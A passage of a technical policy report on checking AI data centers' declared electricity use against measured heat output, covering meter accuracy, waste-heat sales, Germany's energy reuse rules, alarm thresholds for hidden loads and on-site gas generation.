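Small temperature differences probably caused much of the error. At 1,000 kW, the water cooled by only 1.8 K in the heat exchanger. Two sensors, each accurate to 0.1 K, would give an error of almost 8 percent before counting any error in the flow measurement. Hassan and colleagues also blame unsteady flow, poor mixing and heat absorbed by the tank and its surroundings. They took their readings after only 20 minutes, when the system may still have been warming up.

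The calculation is uncertain too. A second tally of the heat at 2,000 kW in the same paper comes to 1,583.5 kW, a shortfall of 21 percent instead of 12. The listed temperatures also match the listed heat only if the flow rose by about 30 percent between the lowest and highest power levels. When the temperature difference is small and nobody has recorded the flow carefully, the result of a heat balance is open to considerable dispute, though this doesn't make the method bad in principle.

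A simpler method was much more accurate at low power. The team switched off the cooling, ran the reactor at 100 kW for an hour and calculated a power of 98 kW from how fast the pool warmed. The test measured the heat stored in the pool, a term that complicates other heat balances. Hassan and colleagues also cite a reactor in Slovenia where researchers reduced the uncertainty to about 2 percent by first heating the pool with electric heaters of known power.

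*The Thermal Power Calibration of the SLOWPOKE-2 SMR* (Al Anid, 2025) applies the same idea in Canada. Al Anid lowered three heaters into the reactor's pool, ran them at five power levels from 1.5 to 9 kW, and recorded how the water warmed. When the reactor was running, the pool's warming indicated a power 10 to 20 percent higher than the control room displayed. A separate heat balance, with an uncertainty of 2 to 10 percent, also gave figures above the displayed power.

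The Bangladeshi heat balance came out below the control room's figure, and the error was more likely in the heat measurement. The Canadian balance came out above its control room's figure, and two methods suggested that the reactor's own instruments were wrong. If the heat and electricity readings at a data center disagreed, an inspector with only one meter for each could not tell which was wrong.

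### What an inspector would need at a data center

An inspector would first have to confirm that every loop leaving the computer halls has a meter. Construction drawings help, but someone also has to walk the site. Missing one loop could leave out much of the flow. Frontier's warm-water system, for example, has three active branches and a fourth in reserve, and one of the active branches carries about half the flow. An inspector could seal a reserve branch's valves shut instead of metering it. If the site sells heat, the pipe to the customer also needs a meter.

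Metering many loops can make the total more accurate than the individual readings, because independent errors partly average out. If ten loops each carry 10 MW and their meters have independent errors of 3 percent, the error in the total is about 1 percent. But errors that all the meters share don't average out. If all ten meters had the same wrong setting for glycol, the total would be off by the same percentage as each reading.

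The IAEA's approach to sensors would work well here. The inspector would own the meters or seal the operator's, and the seals would have to cover the sensors and cables as well as the calculator. If the supply and return water differ by 10 K, moving one temperature sensor so that it reads 1 K wrong changes the measured heat by 10 percent. The sensors should therefore sit in pockets inside the pipe, which the operator could install cheaply during construction. The inspector should also check for pipes that bypass the flow meter.

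The heat that leaves the servers through air needs a separate measurement. In many AI halls, fans blow the warm air over coils full of chilled water, so a meter on the chilled-water loop can measure this heat. Suppose 80 MW of a site's heat enters the coolant loops, where the meters are accurate to 1.7 percent, and 20 MW enters the air. If meters on the chilled water measure the 20 MW to within 3 percent, the total is accurate to about 1.5 percent. If the inspector has to estimate the 20 MW from airflow, with the 14 percent error calculated earlier for a careful survey, the total is accurate only to about 3 percent.

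The meters would still miss some heat, mainly from transformers and battery rooms and through the building's walls. Electricity meters on both sides of a transformer can measure its loss. The inspector also has to match each heat figure with the electricity that produced it. For example, a heat meter on the outdoor side of a chiller records the heat from the chiller's compressor, but one between the servers and the chiller does not.

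The Slovenian and Canadian experiments suggest a way to test the whole metering system. Builders of data centers often use load banks, which are large electric heaters, to test the cooling before the servers arrive. An inspector could attend that test with a separate electricity meter, run the heaters at several power levels and record how much of the heat each loop carried. The inspector would then know about any steady gap, like the missing tenth at Leibniz, before the operator had anything to hide. The inspector could repeat the test on part of the site after a change of pipes, pumps or coolant.

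## What happens to the balance when waste heat is reused?

When a data center sells heat to a town, part of the electricity it uses leaves as heat through a pipe and never reaches the cooling towers or fans outside. Every estimate based on water or outdoor equipment is then too low. But the customer usually meters the heat it buys, and that meter can give a checker a record the operator doesn't control.

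### How the heat reaches a customer

The largest customers for waste heat are district heating networks, which pipe hot water from central plants to homes and offices. heise online's *Google finds customers for waste heat from a data center* mentions indoor swimming pools and hospitals as earlier customers. A greenhouse or a pool may be able to use lukewarm water directly, but most heating networks need hotter water. According to UNEP-CCC, a climate center in Copenhagen linked to the UN Environment Programme, data center heat usually reaches 50°C at most. At Meta's site in Odense, Denmark, the heat starts at 27°C, but the network needs 70°C.

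A heat pump makes up the difference. It works like a chiller, except that the hot side is the useful one. It takes heat from the data center's water and delivers it at a higher temperature, along with the heat from its own electricity. Engineers rate it by its coefficient of performance (COP), the heat it delivers divided by the electricity it uses, so

heat delivered = heat taken from the data center × COP / (COP − 1).

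For a heat pump that takes in heat at 27°C and delivers it at 70°C, the theoretical limit on the coefficient of performance (COP), the heat delivered per unit of electricity used, is 343 / (343 − 300), or about 8, with temperatures in kelvins. Real machines often reach around half of that. With a COP of 4, a heat pump that takes 40 MW of heat from a data center uses 13.3 MW of electricity and delivers 53.3 MW of heat. Heat from liquid that leaves the chips at 55°C, as in NVIDIA's newest design, would need a much smaller temperature increase.

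A checker has to know whose meter records the heat pump's 13.3 MW of electricity. If the heat customer owns the pump, that electricity doesn't pass through the data center's meter, and only 40 MW of the reused heat should be counted in the balance. A checker who added the full 53.3 MW delivered to the network to the heat from the cooling towers would wrongly infer a hidden load of 13.3 MW. If the data center's operator owns the pump, its electricity is part of facility power, and the full 53.3 MW should be counted.

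### The same site in January and July

The table describes an example site that draws a steady 100 MW. In winter, 40 MW of its heat goes to a heat network whose owner runs the heat pump, and the rest goes to cooling towers. The network takes 20 MW in milder months and 5 MW in summer, mostly for hot tap water. The last column shows what a checker would calculate from perfectly measured evaporation, assuming a fixed latent share of 80 percent. The true latent shares come from the earlier table for the same weather.

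| Season | Heat to the network | Heat to the towers | True latent share | Estimate from water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter, 5°C | 40 MW | 60 MW | 60% | 45 MW |
| Spring and autumn, 15°C | 20 MW | 80 MW | 77% | 77 MW |
| Summer, 25°C | 5 MW | 95 MW | 93% | 110 MW |

The servers run at the same power all year, yet the load estimated from water use more than doubles between January and July. Both errors lower the estimate in winter, when the towers evaporate less water per unit of heat and the town wants the most heat.

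If the checker corrects for the weather but not for the heat sent to the network, they would calculate 60 MW in winter. Against a declaration of 100 MW, they might suspect that the operator was sending 40 MW to an undeclared hall. By July, the apparent diversion would have shrunk to 5 MW. This seasonal change suggests heat reuse, since an operator would be unlikely to switch off a hidden hall of AI chips every summer. If each of the three seasons lasts four months, the network takes an average of 21.7 MW, so an annual estimate would be 22 percent too low.

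Heat sales are a bigger problem when the operator is hiding extra load, because they can mask it. Suppose the site declares 100 MW but draws another 20 MW through an undeclared cable. In winter the network takes 40 MW of the 120 MW of heat, and the towers reject the other 80 MW. A checker at the towers would measure 80 MW, less than the declared 100 MW, and would probably attribute the gap to heat sales. Without the network, the towers would reject all 120 MW, and the 20 MW excess would be much harder to explain innocently.

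A count of the cooling equipment should be more reliable. The heating network takes little heat in July and may shut down for repairs, so the operator still needs enough towers or dry coolers for nearly the whole load. Their combined capacity therefore remains a reasonable upper limit on the site's power use. A thermal image taken in January could mislead, because a busy site that is selling most of its heat may have rows of cold fans.

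### The buyer's meter

Adding the buyer's meter reading to the balance removes most of the confusion. In January the meter records 40 MW, which together with the 60 MW from the towers gives the declared 100 MW. A 3 percent meter error would be 1.2 MW, which is about 1 percent of the site's heat and far smaller than the error in the tower estimate.

The meter is also useful because the buyer reads it, and a buyer that pays by the megawatt-hour doesn't want to pay for heat it never received. Suppose the operator declares 100 MW but sends 30 MW to a hidden hall, so that the site produces only 70 MW of heat. The network takes 40 MW and the towers reject 30 MW. To account for all 100 MW, the operator would have to claim that it sold 70 MW. The buyer's invoices would show 40 MW, and over a four-month winter the difference would be about 88,000 MWh.

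This protection doesn't work when the operator understates its heat sales. To hide the undeclared 20 MW in the earlier case, the operator would want the meter to record 20 MW of sales instead of 40, and a buyer has no financial reason to complain about heat it gets for free. The buyer's other records might still show the extra heat. A network that received 58,000 MWh more than it paid for would burn less fuel, or sell more heat to households than it appeared to have bought. A checker should therefore also ask for the network's own energy balance, not just the invoices.

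All of this depends on access, because heat contracts are commercial documents that neither party has to show a foreign inspector unless an agreement requires it. The inspector would want hourly readings from a sealed meter as well as annual bills.

### Three schemes in Denmark and Finland

Real projects differ in how much their records could tell a checker. The annual figures below are plans or design values, not meter readings.

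- **Meta in Odense.** Ramboll's *Largest Danish heat pump installation utilizing surplus heat from data center* describes a plant with a heat output of about 45 MW next to the data center, which was ready in late 2019 and which the company later planned to expand. Ramboll, an engineering firm, designed it for the local heating company, Fjernvarme Fyn, and expects it to recover 215,000 MWh from the data center.
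- **Microsoft in Espoo and Kirkkonummi, near Helsinki.** The energy company Fortum (2026) has built heat pumps that can deliver up to 180 MW from the two sites. Microsoft's heat should arrive in phases from 2027 and eventually cover about 40 percent of the area's demand of 2 million MWh a year, or 800,000 MWh.
- **Google in Hamina, Finland.** GlobalSpec describes a 5 MW heat pump plant that can produce 40,000 MWh a year for the network of Haminan Energia, the city's energy company. Business Finland's *Google announced an expansion of its Hamina data center* gives late 2025 as the planned start.

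Published figures for Odense differ, so a checker could easily use the wrong one. Ramboll gives 215,000 MWh, while UNEP-CCC gives 260,000 MWh for the plant's two phases. The International Renewable Energy Agency's *Waste heat recovery from data centres* says that Meta designed the site to donate up to 100,000 MWh, which may describe an earlier stage of the project. The other two figures could both be right if Ramboll counts the heat taken from the data center and UNEP-CCC counts the heat delivered to the town. The difference of 45,000 MWh would then be the heat pumps' electricity, which implies a COP of 5.8. That is efficient but plausible, because the network's water comes back at 40°C and the heat pumps can warm it in stages.

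Espoo's figures allow a rough estimate of the data centers' power. Fortum expects to use about 75 percent of their waste heat over the year, with very little demand in summer. If all 800,000 MWh comes from the servers and their supporting equipment, the two sites would produce about 1,070,000 MWh of heat a year, an average of 122 MW. If the 800,000 MWh includes the heat pumps' electricity at a COP of 4, the average is 91 MW. An outsider can therefore estimate the planned average power at roughly 90 to 120 MW without seeing an electricity bill. Meter readings from the finished scheme would give a more reliable estimate.

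But a checker would have to take those readings from the pipe that carries the data center's heat to the plants. The Finnish plants also have electric boilers, with a capacity of 200 MW, and 40 heat pumps that draw heat from the outdoor air. The plants were already supplying the network in May 2026, before they had received any heat from Microsoft. Anyone who treated their total output as data center heat would have credited Microsoft with a load that did not yet exist. The plants' 800 MWh of storage could also shift heat from one day to the next.

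### When the buyer's record fails

The heat meter provides an independent check only if the heat's buyer and seller are separate, as they are in Espoo. According to the City of Espoo's *The Hepokorpi Project* (2026), Microsoft runs the data centers and provides the heat, while Fortum captures it and transfers it to the network. If one company owned both the servers and the heating network, it would also control the meter. A city-owned utility may bargain hard with Google, but if its own government were hiding computing power from a treaty partner, that government could presumably tell both sides what to record.

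The price of the heat also affects how closely the buyer checks the meter reading. Google's *Our first offsite heat recovery project lands in Finland* says that the company will provide Hamina's heat free of charge, so Haminan Energia has no invoice to dispute. It may well meter the heat anyway, because it needs to know how much more to produce, but a reading gets less scrutiny when no payment depends on it. Free or at-cost heat could become common. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, says that data center operators are willing to hand over heat at no profit. A buyer who paid only the costs would have less to lose from a wrong reading.

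Google's annual figure of 40,000 MWh would also be a poor substitute for a meter. A 5 MW plant would have to run at full output for 8,000 hours, or about 11 months, to produce that much heat. The figure therefore looks more like what the plant could produce than what a town would use, because towns need less heat in summer.

Heat lost from the pipes matters little if the meter is near the data center. *Planning Waste-to-Energy-Coupled AI Data Centers* (He, Qu and Zuo, 2026) uses losses of 10 to 40 watts per meter for modern insulated pipe. At that rate, a 5-kilometer pipe would lose 50 to 200 kW, at most half a percent of 40 MW. A town's whole network is much longer, and 200 kilometers of pipe losing 25 watts per meter would lose 5 MW, as much as the town takes from the data center in summer in the worked example. A checker who tried to work out the data center's heat output from household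 heating bills would miss all of that loss.

### The energy reuse factor and Germany's rules

The energy reuse factor (ERF) is the energy that a data center passes on for use elsewhere, divided by all the energy it consumes over the same period. The 100 MW site above consumes 876,000 MWh a year and passes on about 190,000 MWh, so its ERF is about 22 percent.

A minimum energy reuse factor (ERF), the share of a site's energy that is reused, gives operators a reason to declare too little electricity. A site that uses 876,000 MWh and sells 150,000 MWh of heat has an ERF of 17 percent. If the law requires 20 percent, the operator could sell more heat, or could appear to comply by declaring only 750,000 MWh of electricity. The buyer's meter would show 150,000 MWh of heat whether the operator declared the true figure or the false one, so a checker still needs to measure the heat that the operator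 doesn't sell.

Germany adopted such a minimum in its Energy Efficiency Act of 2023. Greenpeace's *EnEfG Novelle* puts the requirement for new data centers at 10 percent from 2026, 15 percent by 2027 and 20 percent by 2028. According to Bitkom (2026), EU law requires only reporting and a cost-benefit analysis of heat reuse, so the quota is Germany's addition.

In June 2026 the German government proposed to loosen the rules. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026) keeps the three percentages but gives each new site four years to reach them. It lets operators count heat they use in their own offices, and a site connected to a heating network may fall below the minimum. The quota doesn't apply at all in several cases, including:

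- when the operator of a nearby network does not accept an offer of heat at cost within six months;
- when a town or network operator has signed an agreement to build or permit a network that could meet the quota within ten years;
- when a cost-benefit analysis shows that no reasonable connection exists.

The bill reached the Bundestag, the German parliament, in September. Oder (2026), in *Anhörung zum Energieeffizienzgesetz*, reported on October 5 that environmental groups and industry disagreed about it ahead of a committee hearing. Jendrischik (2026), in *Abwärme Rechenzentren*, cites an estimate by the research institute Fraunhofer ISI that the exemptions would leave 80 terawatt-hours of heat unused by 2045. More exemptions also mean fewer sites where a checker can use a heat buyer's meter.

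The bill's reporting duty is probably more useful for verification than its quota. Every data center with an energy input above 1 MW would report to a federal agency its annual waste heat, its maximum thermal power and how the heat varies over the year. This is close to a declaration of heat output, which a checker could compare with declared power. However, the operator supplies both figures, and if it were lying carefully, it would make them agree. An operator could also skip the yearly update if its last report was less than four years old, which is a long time at an AI site. The bill's spot checks cover the separate data center reports but not these entries, and the public version may leave out trade secrets and security-sensitive details.

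The bill's definition of PUE excludes the electricity used by equipment that only upgrades waste heat, which could mislead a checker estimating IT power. Suppose a site uses 83.3 MW for IT, 16.7 MW for cooling and losses, and 13.3 MW for its own heat pump. Its official PUE is 1.2, and dividing the total heat of 113.3 MW by that figure gives 94 MW of IT power, which is 13 percent too high.

### Rivers, the sea and the ground

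Fortum notes that most of the world's data centers release their heat into the air or nearby water. Google's Hamina site uses seawater from the Gulf of Finland for cooling, according to Site Selection. In such a system, pumps bring in cold water, heat exchangers warm it, and it flows back out. The system doesn't evaporate water in a cooling tower, although the warmed sea or river later loses the heat from its surface.

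Water records are then misleading unless the checker knows the cooling design. At the earlier figure of 2.4 cubic meters a second, a 100 MW site that warms its cooling water by 10°C would take in 76 billion liters a year and consume almost none of it. The near-zero consumption might suggest that the site was idle. A checker who instead assumed that all the withdrawn water evaporated would calculate a power use of 5,800 MW from the benchmark of 1.48 liters per kilowatt-hour.

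An inspector could instead meter the intake and outfall pipes as if they were a coolant loop, without entering the computer halls. Measuring the river itself would work much less well, because the same 100 MW would warm a river flowing at 100 cubic meters a second by only 0.24°C once the water had mixed. That is less than the error in the satellite temperatures at Yongbyon.

Underground storage moves heat between seasons. IRENA describes storing surplus summer heat to warm buildings in winter. Suppose a site puts 20 MW into the ground for four months, a total of 58,400 MWh. A tank would need about 5 million cubic meters of water to hold that much heat with a 10°C temperature rise, so operators would use rock or groundwater instead. If 70 percent of the heat comes back over the four winter months, it adds an average of 14 MW to the heating supply. A checker who didn't know about the store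 would find 20 MW missing in summer. If the buyer's meter came after the store, the checker would also find 14 MW too much in winter and might suspect a hidden load.

Metering the pipes into and out of the ground solves both problems. An operator could also leave heat in the ground permanently, but the rock or groundwater would then warm every year, and temperature sensors in a few boreholes would show it.

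### Cooling with somebody else's heat

In all these cases a checker who watches only the towers sees too little heat. Absorption cooling has the opposite effect. An absorption chiller uses heat in place of most of a compressor's electricity. In the common type, water evaporates at low pressure and cools the data center's chilled water. A salt solution, usually of lithium bromide, absorbs the vapor. Hot water from outside then drives the vapor out of the solution so that it can condense and start again. A cooling tower has to remove both the heat from the data center and the heat that drives the process:

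heat rejected = cooling × (1 + 1 / COP),

where the COP of an absorption chiller is its cooling divided by its driving heat.

He and colleagues calculate how this would work with hot water from a plant that burns 1,500 tonnes of municipal waste a day. The plant sends out 78.1 MW of heat, of which 70.7 MW arrives at a data center 20 kilometers away. At a COP of 0.75, that heat provides 53.0 MW of cooling. The towers must reject both amounts, 123.7 MW in total, plus a little for pumps. An electric chiller with a COP of 3.5 would provide the same cooling with 15.1 MW of electricity and reject only 68.1 MW. Switching to absorption cooling increases the heat the towers reject by 82 percent. He and colleagues estimate that it saves 8.0 MW of electricity after accounting for pumps and other auxiliary equipment.

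A checker who assumed that all the heat at the cooling towers came from electricity would suspect a hidden load of about 70 MW at a site that had declared its power use accurately. In *Waste-to-Energy-Coupled AI Data Centers*, He and Qu (2025) warn that an ordinary PUE is no longer comparable when outside heat drives the cooling, and they add a second ratio that counts the delivered heat as an input. For a site with 45 MW of IT power, 53 MW of facility power and 70.7 MW of outside heat, the ordinary PUE would be 1.18 and the second ratio would be 2.75. Multiplying the IT power by 2.75 gives the 123.7 MW of heat at the towers, so the second ratio is the right one for a heat balance.

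These are planning models, not measurements from a working site, and they may not suit the largest AI campuses. He and colleagues calculate that a campus with 1 GW of IT capacity running at 70 percent would need between 3 and 148 such waste plants to cover all its cooling, depending on the assumptions. Smaller schemes that cover part of the cooling seem more likely.

Even a small scheme could help an operator hide undeclared servers, because the operator could claim that their heat came from outside. A meter on the incoming hot water would test the claim, and here too the seller has its own record. The inspector's meter should be at the data center's end of the pipe, because He et al. assume that the pipe loses 7.4 MW, and a loss that large could conceal the heat from a sizable hall. The real loss is probably much smaller. At their middle figure of 25 watts per meter, 20 kilometers of pipe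 would lose only 0.5 MW. They get 7.4 MW by applying the percentage loss for a pipe carrying 5 MW to one carrying 78 MW.

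## How large a hidden load would the comparison reveal?

At a site that declares 1 gigawatt, good heat meters would reveal a hidden load as small as about 90 megawatts, enough to run about 90,000 AI chips. Water records would miss loads two to five times as large, and equipment counts would miss even larger ones. These figures combine the errors from the earlier sections with a few assumptions, and nobody appears to have tested them at an AI site. The data for such a test are scarce. *A Closed-Loop Thermal Dynamic Model for AI Data Center Cooling Load Simulation* (2026) notes that time-synchronized measurements of how much electricity these sites' cooling systems use are rarely public.

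### Setting an alarm threshold

The comparison is a subtraction:

difference = heat-side estimate − declared power.

Neither figure is exact, so the difference will seldom be zero even at an honest site. The standard error describes how far off a measurement typically is. If errors follow the usual bell curve, about two-thirds of measurements fall within one standard error of the truth. When the errors in heat and electricity are independent, they combine as

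error of the difference = √(heat error² + electricity error²).

The checker raises an alarm when the difference, in either direction, exceeds a chosen multiple of this combined error. A three-sigma alarm uses a multiple of three.

Any threshold allows two kinds of mistake. A false alarm occurs when measurement error alone pushes the difference over the threshold at a site with no hidden load. A missed case occurs when there is a hidden load but the difference stays under the threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed cases.

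Nuclear inspectors choose the false alarm rate before they run the test. The IAEA's safeguards glossary describes this rate as generally small and gives 1 percent as an example. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 1 percent rate corresponds to an alarm threshold of about 2.6 standard errors. A threshold of three standard errors would produce a false alarm about once in 370 comparisons. Checking 100 honest sites every month would therefore produce about 12 false alarms a year at the 1 percent rate, but about three with the higher threshold.

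An alarm is a reason to ask questions. The IAEA calls an inconsistency between records a discrepancy, and concludes that nuclear material may be missing only if nobody can find an innocent cause. A data center inspector would first have to rule out many innocent causes, including heat sales and wrongly set meters.

### A site that declares 1 GW

Suppose the heat balance has a standard error of 3 percent. That is what the earlier example gave when an inspector metered most of the heat in pipes and estimated the rest from airflow. Suppose also that the electricity meters are good to 0.5 percent, which is an assumption. Then:

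- The heat error is 30 MW and the electricity error is 5 MW.
- The combined error is √(30² + 5²), or about 30 MW.
- A three-sigma alarm needs a difference of about 91 MW.

Better electricity meters would hardly help, since even perfect ones would lower the threshold only to 90 MW. Metering the remaining heat in the chilled-water pipes would cut the heat error to about 1.5 percent and the threshold to 47 MW.

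A hidden load of exactly 91 MW would set off the alarm half the time, because measurement error is as likely to shrink the difference as to enlarge it. A load of about 135 MW would set it off nine times out of ten, and a load of 50 MW about one time in ten.

At Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about 1 kW each, 91 MW could run roughly 90,000 H100-equivalents, or somewhat fewer if the 91 MW must also power their cooling. The power needed per H100-equivalent is falling quickly. At Google's Omaha campus, Epoch AI estimates 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power, or 1.2 kW each, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028, or 0.44 kW each. At those rates, 91 MW would run 76,000 H100-equivalents now and 208,000 in 2028, so a checker with equally accurate meters would miss almost three times as much computing.

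Even 90,000 H100-equivalents is a lot of computing by the standards of proposed agreements. Epoch AI defines an H100-equivalent by its peak rate for 8-bit arithmetic, about 2 × 10^15 operations a second. If the chips achieved half of that, 90,000 of them would perform about 9 × 10^19 operations a second. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's survey, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, and two other proposals set the limit at 10^27. A training run on the hidden chips would pass the lower limit in about three hours and the higher one in a little over four months.

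This heat comparison is too coarse to enforce the lower limit. It could help enforce the higher one if the inspector made the comparison at least every couple of months.

### Water records, equipment counts and smaller sites

The same formula needs standard errors, but the earlier cooling-tower example gave ranges. When the true heat was 100 MW, make-up water alone implied 75 to 144 MW, and adding a blowdown meter narrowed this to 84–123 MW. Because some real towers fall outside the assumptions behind those ranges, it seems reasonable to assume that each range extends about two standard errors either side of its middle. This gives standard errors of about 16 percent for make-up water alone and 10 percent with the blowdown meter.

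Weather data would reduce the error further. Unknown fan speeds would then contribute an error of about 4 percent. If imperfections in the tower model are assumed to contribute 6 percent, the combined error is 7 percent. These water figures apply only to a site that sends all its heat through cooling towers.

Epoch AI estimates IT power from counts of fans and chillers, and expects 80 percent of these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a three-sigma error is a factor of 2.2. For a site with a declared IT power of 1 GW, an estimate would therefore have to be below about 450 MW or above 2.2 GW to contradict the declaration. Even an estimate above 2.2 GW might not mean there is a hidden load, because the extra equipment might be spare or waiting for a new hall.

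The table gives the three-sigma thresholds. All rows except the first assume an electricity error of 0.5 percent.

| Method | Standard error | Threshold at 1 GW | Threshold at 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat meters, looking for change after a supervised calibration | 0.7% (assumed) | 22 MW | 2.2 MW |
| Heat meters on every loop, including chilled water | 1.5% (earlier example) | 47 MW | 4.7 MW |
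| Heat meters, with some heat estimated from airflow | 3% (earlier example) | 91 MW | 9.1 MW |
| Make-up, blowdown and weather | 7% (assumed) | 210 MW | 21 MW |
| Make-up and blowdown | 10% (assumed) | 300 MW | 30 MW |
| Make-up only | 16% (assumed) | 480 MW | 48 MW |
| Equipment count | Factor of 1.3 (from the factor of 1.4) | 550 MW too little, or 1,200 MW too much | 55 MW too little, or 120 MW too much |

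At 1 kW each, every megawatt in the table is 1,000 H100-equivalents.

The thresholds at the smaller site are a tenth as large because the errors are percentages. A 9.1 MW load is close to the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite searches start to miss separate data centers. So at a 100 MW site, heat meters could reveal an undeclared hall about as small as the smallest separate data center a satellite search might find.

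Ten 100 MW sites are also easier to check than one 1 GW site, if their errors are independent and so partly cancel. The combined error of the ten differences is about 10 MW, so a total difference of 29 MW would set off an alarm.

### Why more data helps only up to a point

Averaging many readings reduces random error, which varies from one reading to the next, but it does not reduce a constant bias. For example, a heat meter set for plain water would read about 15 percent too high in a loop that is half glycol. At a 1 GW site, that is an error of 150 MW, and it would be as large after a year of readings as after a week.

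Suppose the 3 percent error consists of a random error of 2 percent in each day's figure and a constant bias of about 2.2 percent, which combine to 3 percent by the same square-root rule. Averaging over 30 days divides the random part by √30, which leaves less than 0.4 percent, but the bias remains. The threshold at the 1 GW site falls from 91 MW to 69 MW after a month and 68 MW after a year. If the whole 3 percent were random, a month of averaging would lower the threshold to 22 MW.

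Even the random part of the error may shrink more slowly than this. Dividing by √30 assumes that the daily errors are independent, but an estimate from cooling-tower water can be wrong in the same direction throughout a cold spell.

Bias also makes repeated alarms at one site weaker evidence of a hidden load. A single miscalibrated meter would be enough to show an excess of 100 MW for twelve months in a row, so the twelve readings can't be counted as independent evidence. Bias would also concentrate the false alarms at a few sites, where they would recur every month, and the other sites would have none.

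Long averages can hide a temporary load, too. A hidden hall that draws 120 MW for 30 days adds 120 MW to that month's average but only about 10 MW to the year's. An inspector should therefore look at both monthly and annual figures, even though the monthly figures have more random error.

### Calibrating the comparison under supervision

A constant bias does little harm if inspectors only want to know whether something has changed. During a calibration period, they stay at the site, confirm which equipment is running and record the ratio of metered heat to metered electricity. If the ratio later rises from 0.94 to 0.99, a 1 GW site is releasing roughly 50 MW more heat without a matching rise in metered electricity, whatever caused the original gap.

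If the calibration lasts 30 days and the inspector later compares it with another 30-day average, each average has a random error of a little under 0.4 percent. If the meters also drift by 0.5 percent in between, the combined error is about 0.7 percent, and the alarm threshold falls to 22 MW. The drift and the random errors contribute about equally to that error. Collecting more data would shrink only the random errors, so the inspector would also need to recheck the sensors.

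If an undeclared load is already running during the calibration, its heat becomes part of the baseline ratio and later comparisons won't reveal it. To rule this out, inspectors would need to trace the power cables and coolant loops during the calibration, or calibrate with electric heaters before the servers arrive.

Calibrating at several loads and in at least two seasons would be safer. A ratio measured in a half-empty hall in July may not hold for a full one in January, when more heat escapes through the walls and the chillers may be off.

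Reactor operators usually monitor a reactor's power with neutron detectors, but Hassan and colleagues note that thermal methods remain the standard for calibrating that power. Once an operator has adjusted the detectors to match the heat measurement, agreement between them no longer shows that either was right. A calibrated data center has the same limitation, so the absolute check is still worth making, even though its threshold is much higher.

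### Are the two accounts independent?

The formula for the combined error assumes that errors in the heat and electricity figures are independent. If both figures come from the same source, their errors can cancel in the comparison. Suppose the operator's software at a 1 GW site stores both sets of readings, and a scaling fault makes both 10 percent too low. The two figures would still agree, but each would be 100 MW too low.

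Deliberate falsification is a bigger concern than honest faults. An operator that supplies both the power and cooling data can supply matching false figures, and the comparison then tests only whether its records are consistent. At least one set of data therefore has to come from someone else. The IAEA's standard agreements address this by letting inspectors make independent measurements and check that instruments are working and calibrated.

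A water utility or a heating network may have its own record of a site's heat, but a dry-cooled site has no such outside record, so inspectors would have to own or seal its heat meters.

The comparison would also miss a hall of any size that had its own power supply and cooling, both outside the metered boundary, because the hall would add nothing to either the electricity or the heat measurement. Better meters or a longer calibration would not change that. The comparison can reveal a load when its electricity bypasses the meter but its heat enters the metered cooling system, or the reverse.

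Finding such a hall is a search problem. Koopmanschap and Barten include electricity records among the search methods, but note that using them requires the utility's cooperation. The utility won't have a record of any electricity the hall generates itself.

Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers of verification, ranging from security features in chips to whistleblower programs, each of which could in principle verify compliance alone. They classify satellite images as a less robust supplement, and a heat comparison probably belongs in the same category. It would fit best alongside their proposal to place sensors such as power meters in data centers and check that the declared computing adds up to the expected total. That check fails if some chips draw power from an unmetered cable, but a heat comparison might reveal the undeclared power use.

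### Sites that generate their own electricity

Heat measurements are most useful at sites that generate their own power, which a meter at the grid connection misses.

Only a few data centers generate their own power on site so far, but they include some of the largest AI data centers. In *Bypassing the Grid*, a report from the energy tracker Cleanview, Thomas counts about 2 GW of on-site generation operating at four US projects in mid-2026. Gas turbines for the Colossus 1 and 2 sites near Memphis account for 1,498 MW, ten turbines at Stargate Abilene in Texas for 360 MW, and a Vantage site in Sterling, Virginia, for 132 MW. Thomas expects the total to reach around 3 GW by the end of 2026, mainly because of two 200 MW plants for Meta in New Albany, Ohio.

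In *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, Martos (2026) counts 189 GW of gas-fired capacity in development in the United States to power data centers directly. Only 16.9 GW of it was under construction, and much of the rest may never be built.

The turbines at Abilene are public knowledge, but they illustrate how much power a grid meter could miss. By Epoch AI's estimate of 147 MW per building, the eight buildings would draw about 1,180 MW at full load. A heat balance with a 3 percent error would have a three-sigma threshold of 107 MW at that load. If the turbines ran at full output and the declaration covered only grid power, the heat would exceed the declaration by 360 MW, more than three times the threshold.

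Colossus 2 shows that outsiders can be badly wrong about how much generation a site has. Its main power plant is in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from the data center in Memphis, Tennessee. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* that by July 2026, Mississippi regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines at the plant, more than double the number that SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX, had previously acknowledged. Gaffney puts the plant's capacity at about 1,775 MW. If the turbines were of similar size, SpaceXAI had failed to acknowledge at least 900 MW.

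That is well above every threshold for heat meters and water records at a 1 GW site. However, the discrepancy was in the number of turbines, some of which may have been spares, so it doesn't show that SpaceXAI misreported its electricity use.

Permits would normally help outsiders count generators, but Mississippi had decided to let portable equipment run for up to a year without an air permit. Journalists instead used drone footage and a thermal image as evidence that turbines were running (Simon, 2026, *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations*).

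The supply at Southaven is also changing. SpaceXAI has agreed to remove all 69 temporary turbines by 2027, according to *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027* (Nguyen, 2026). *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the state permit board upheld a permit for 41 permanent turbines in November. A declaration of on-site generation would need frequent updates at a site like this.

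Generators complicate the heat balance because they also give off heat. A gas turbine that turns 35 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity must burn gas at a rate of about 1,030 MW to produce 360 MW. The other 670 MW leaves mostly in the exhaust, and the servers turn the 360 MW of electricity into heat too. A checker who managed to measure all the heat from the site and attributed it to electricity would estimate almost three times the turbines' actual electrical output.

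The type of generator affects the size of this error. Martos notes that simple gas turbines and engines are less efficient than combined-cycle plants, which use the exhaust to make steam and generate more electricity. The less efficient types make up nearly half of the gas generation proposed for data centers, compared with 17 percent of that proposed for other projects worldwide.

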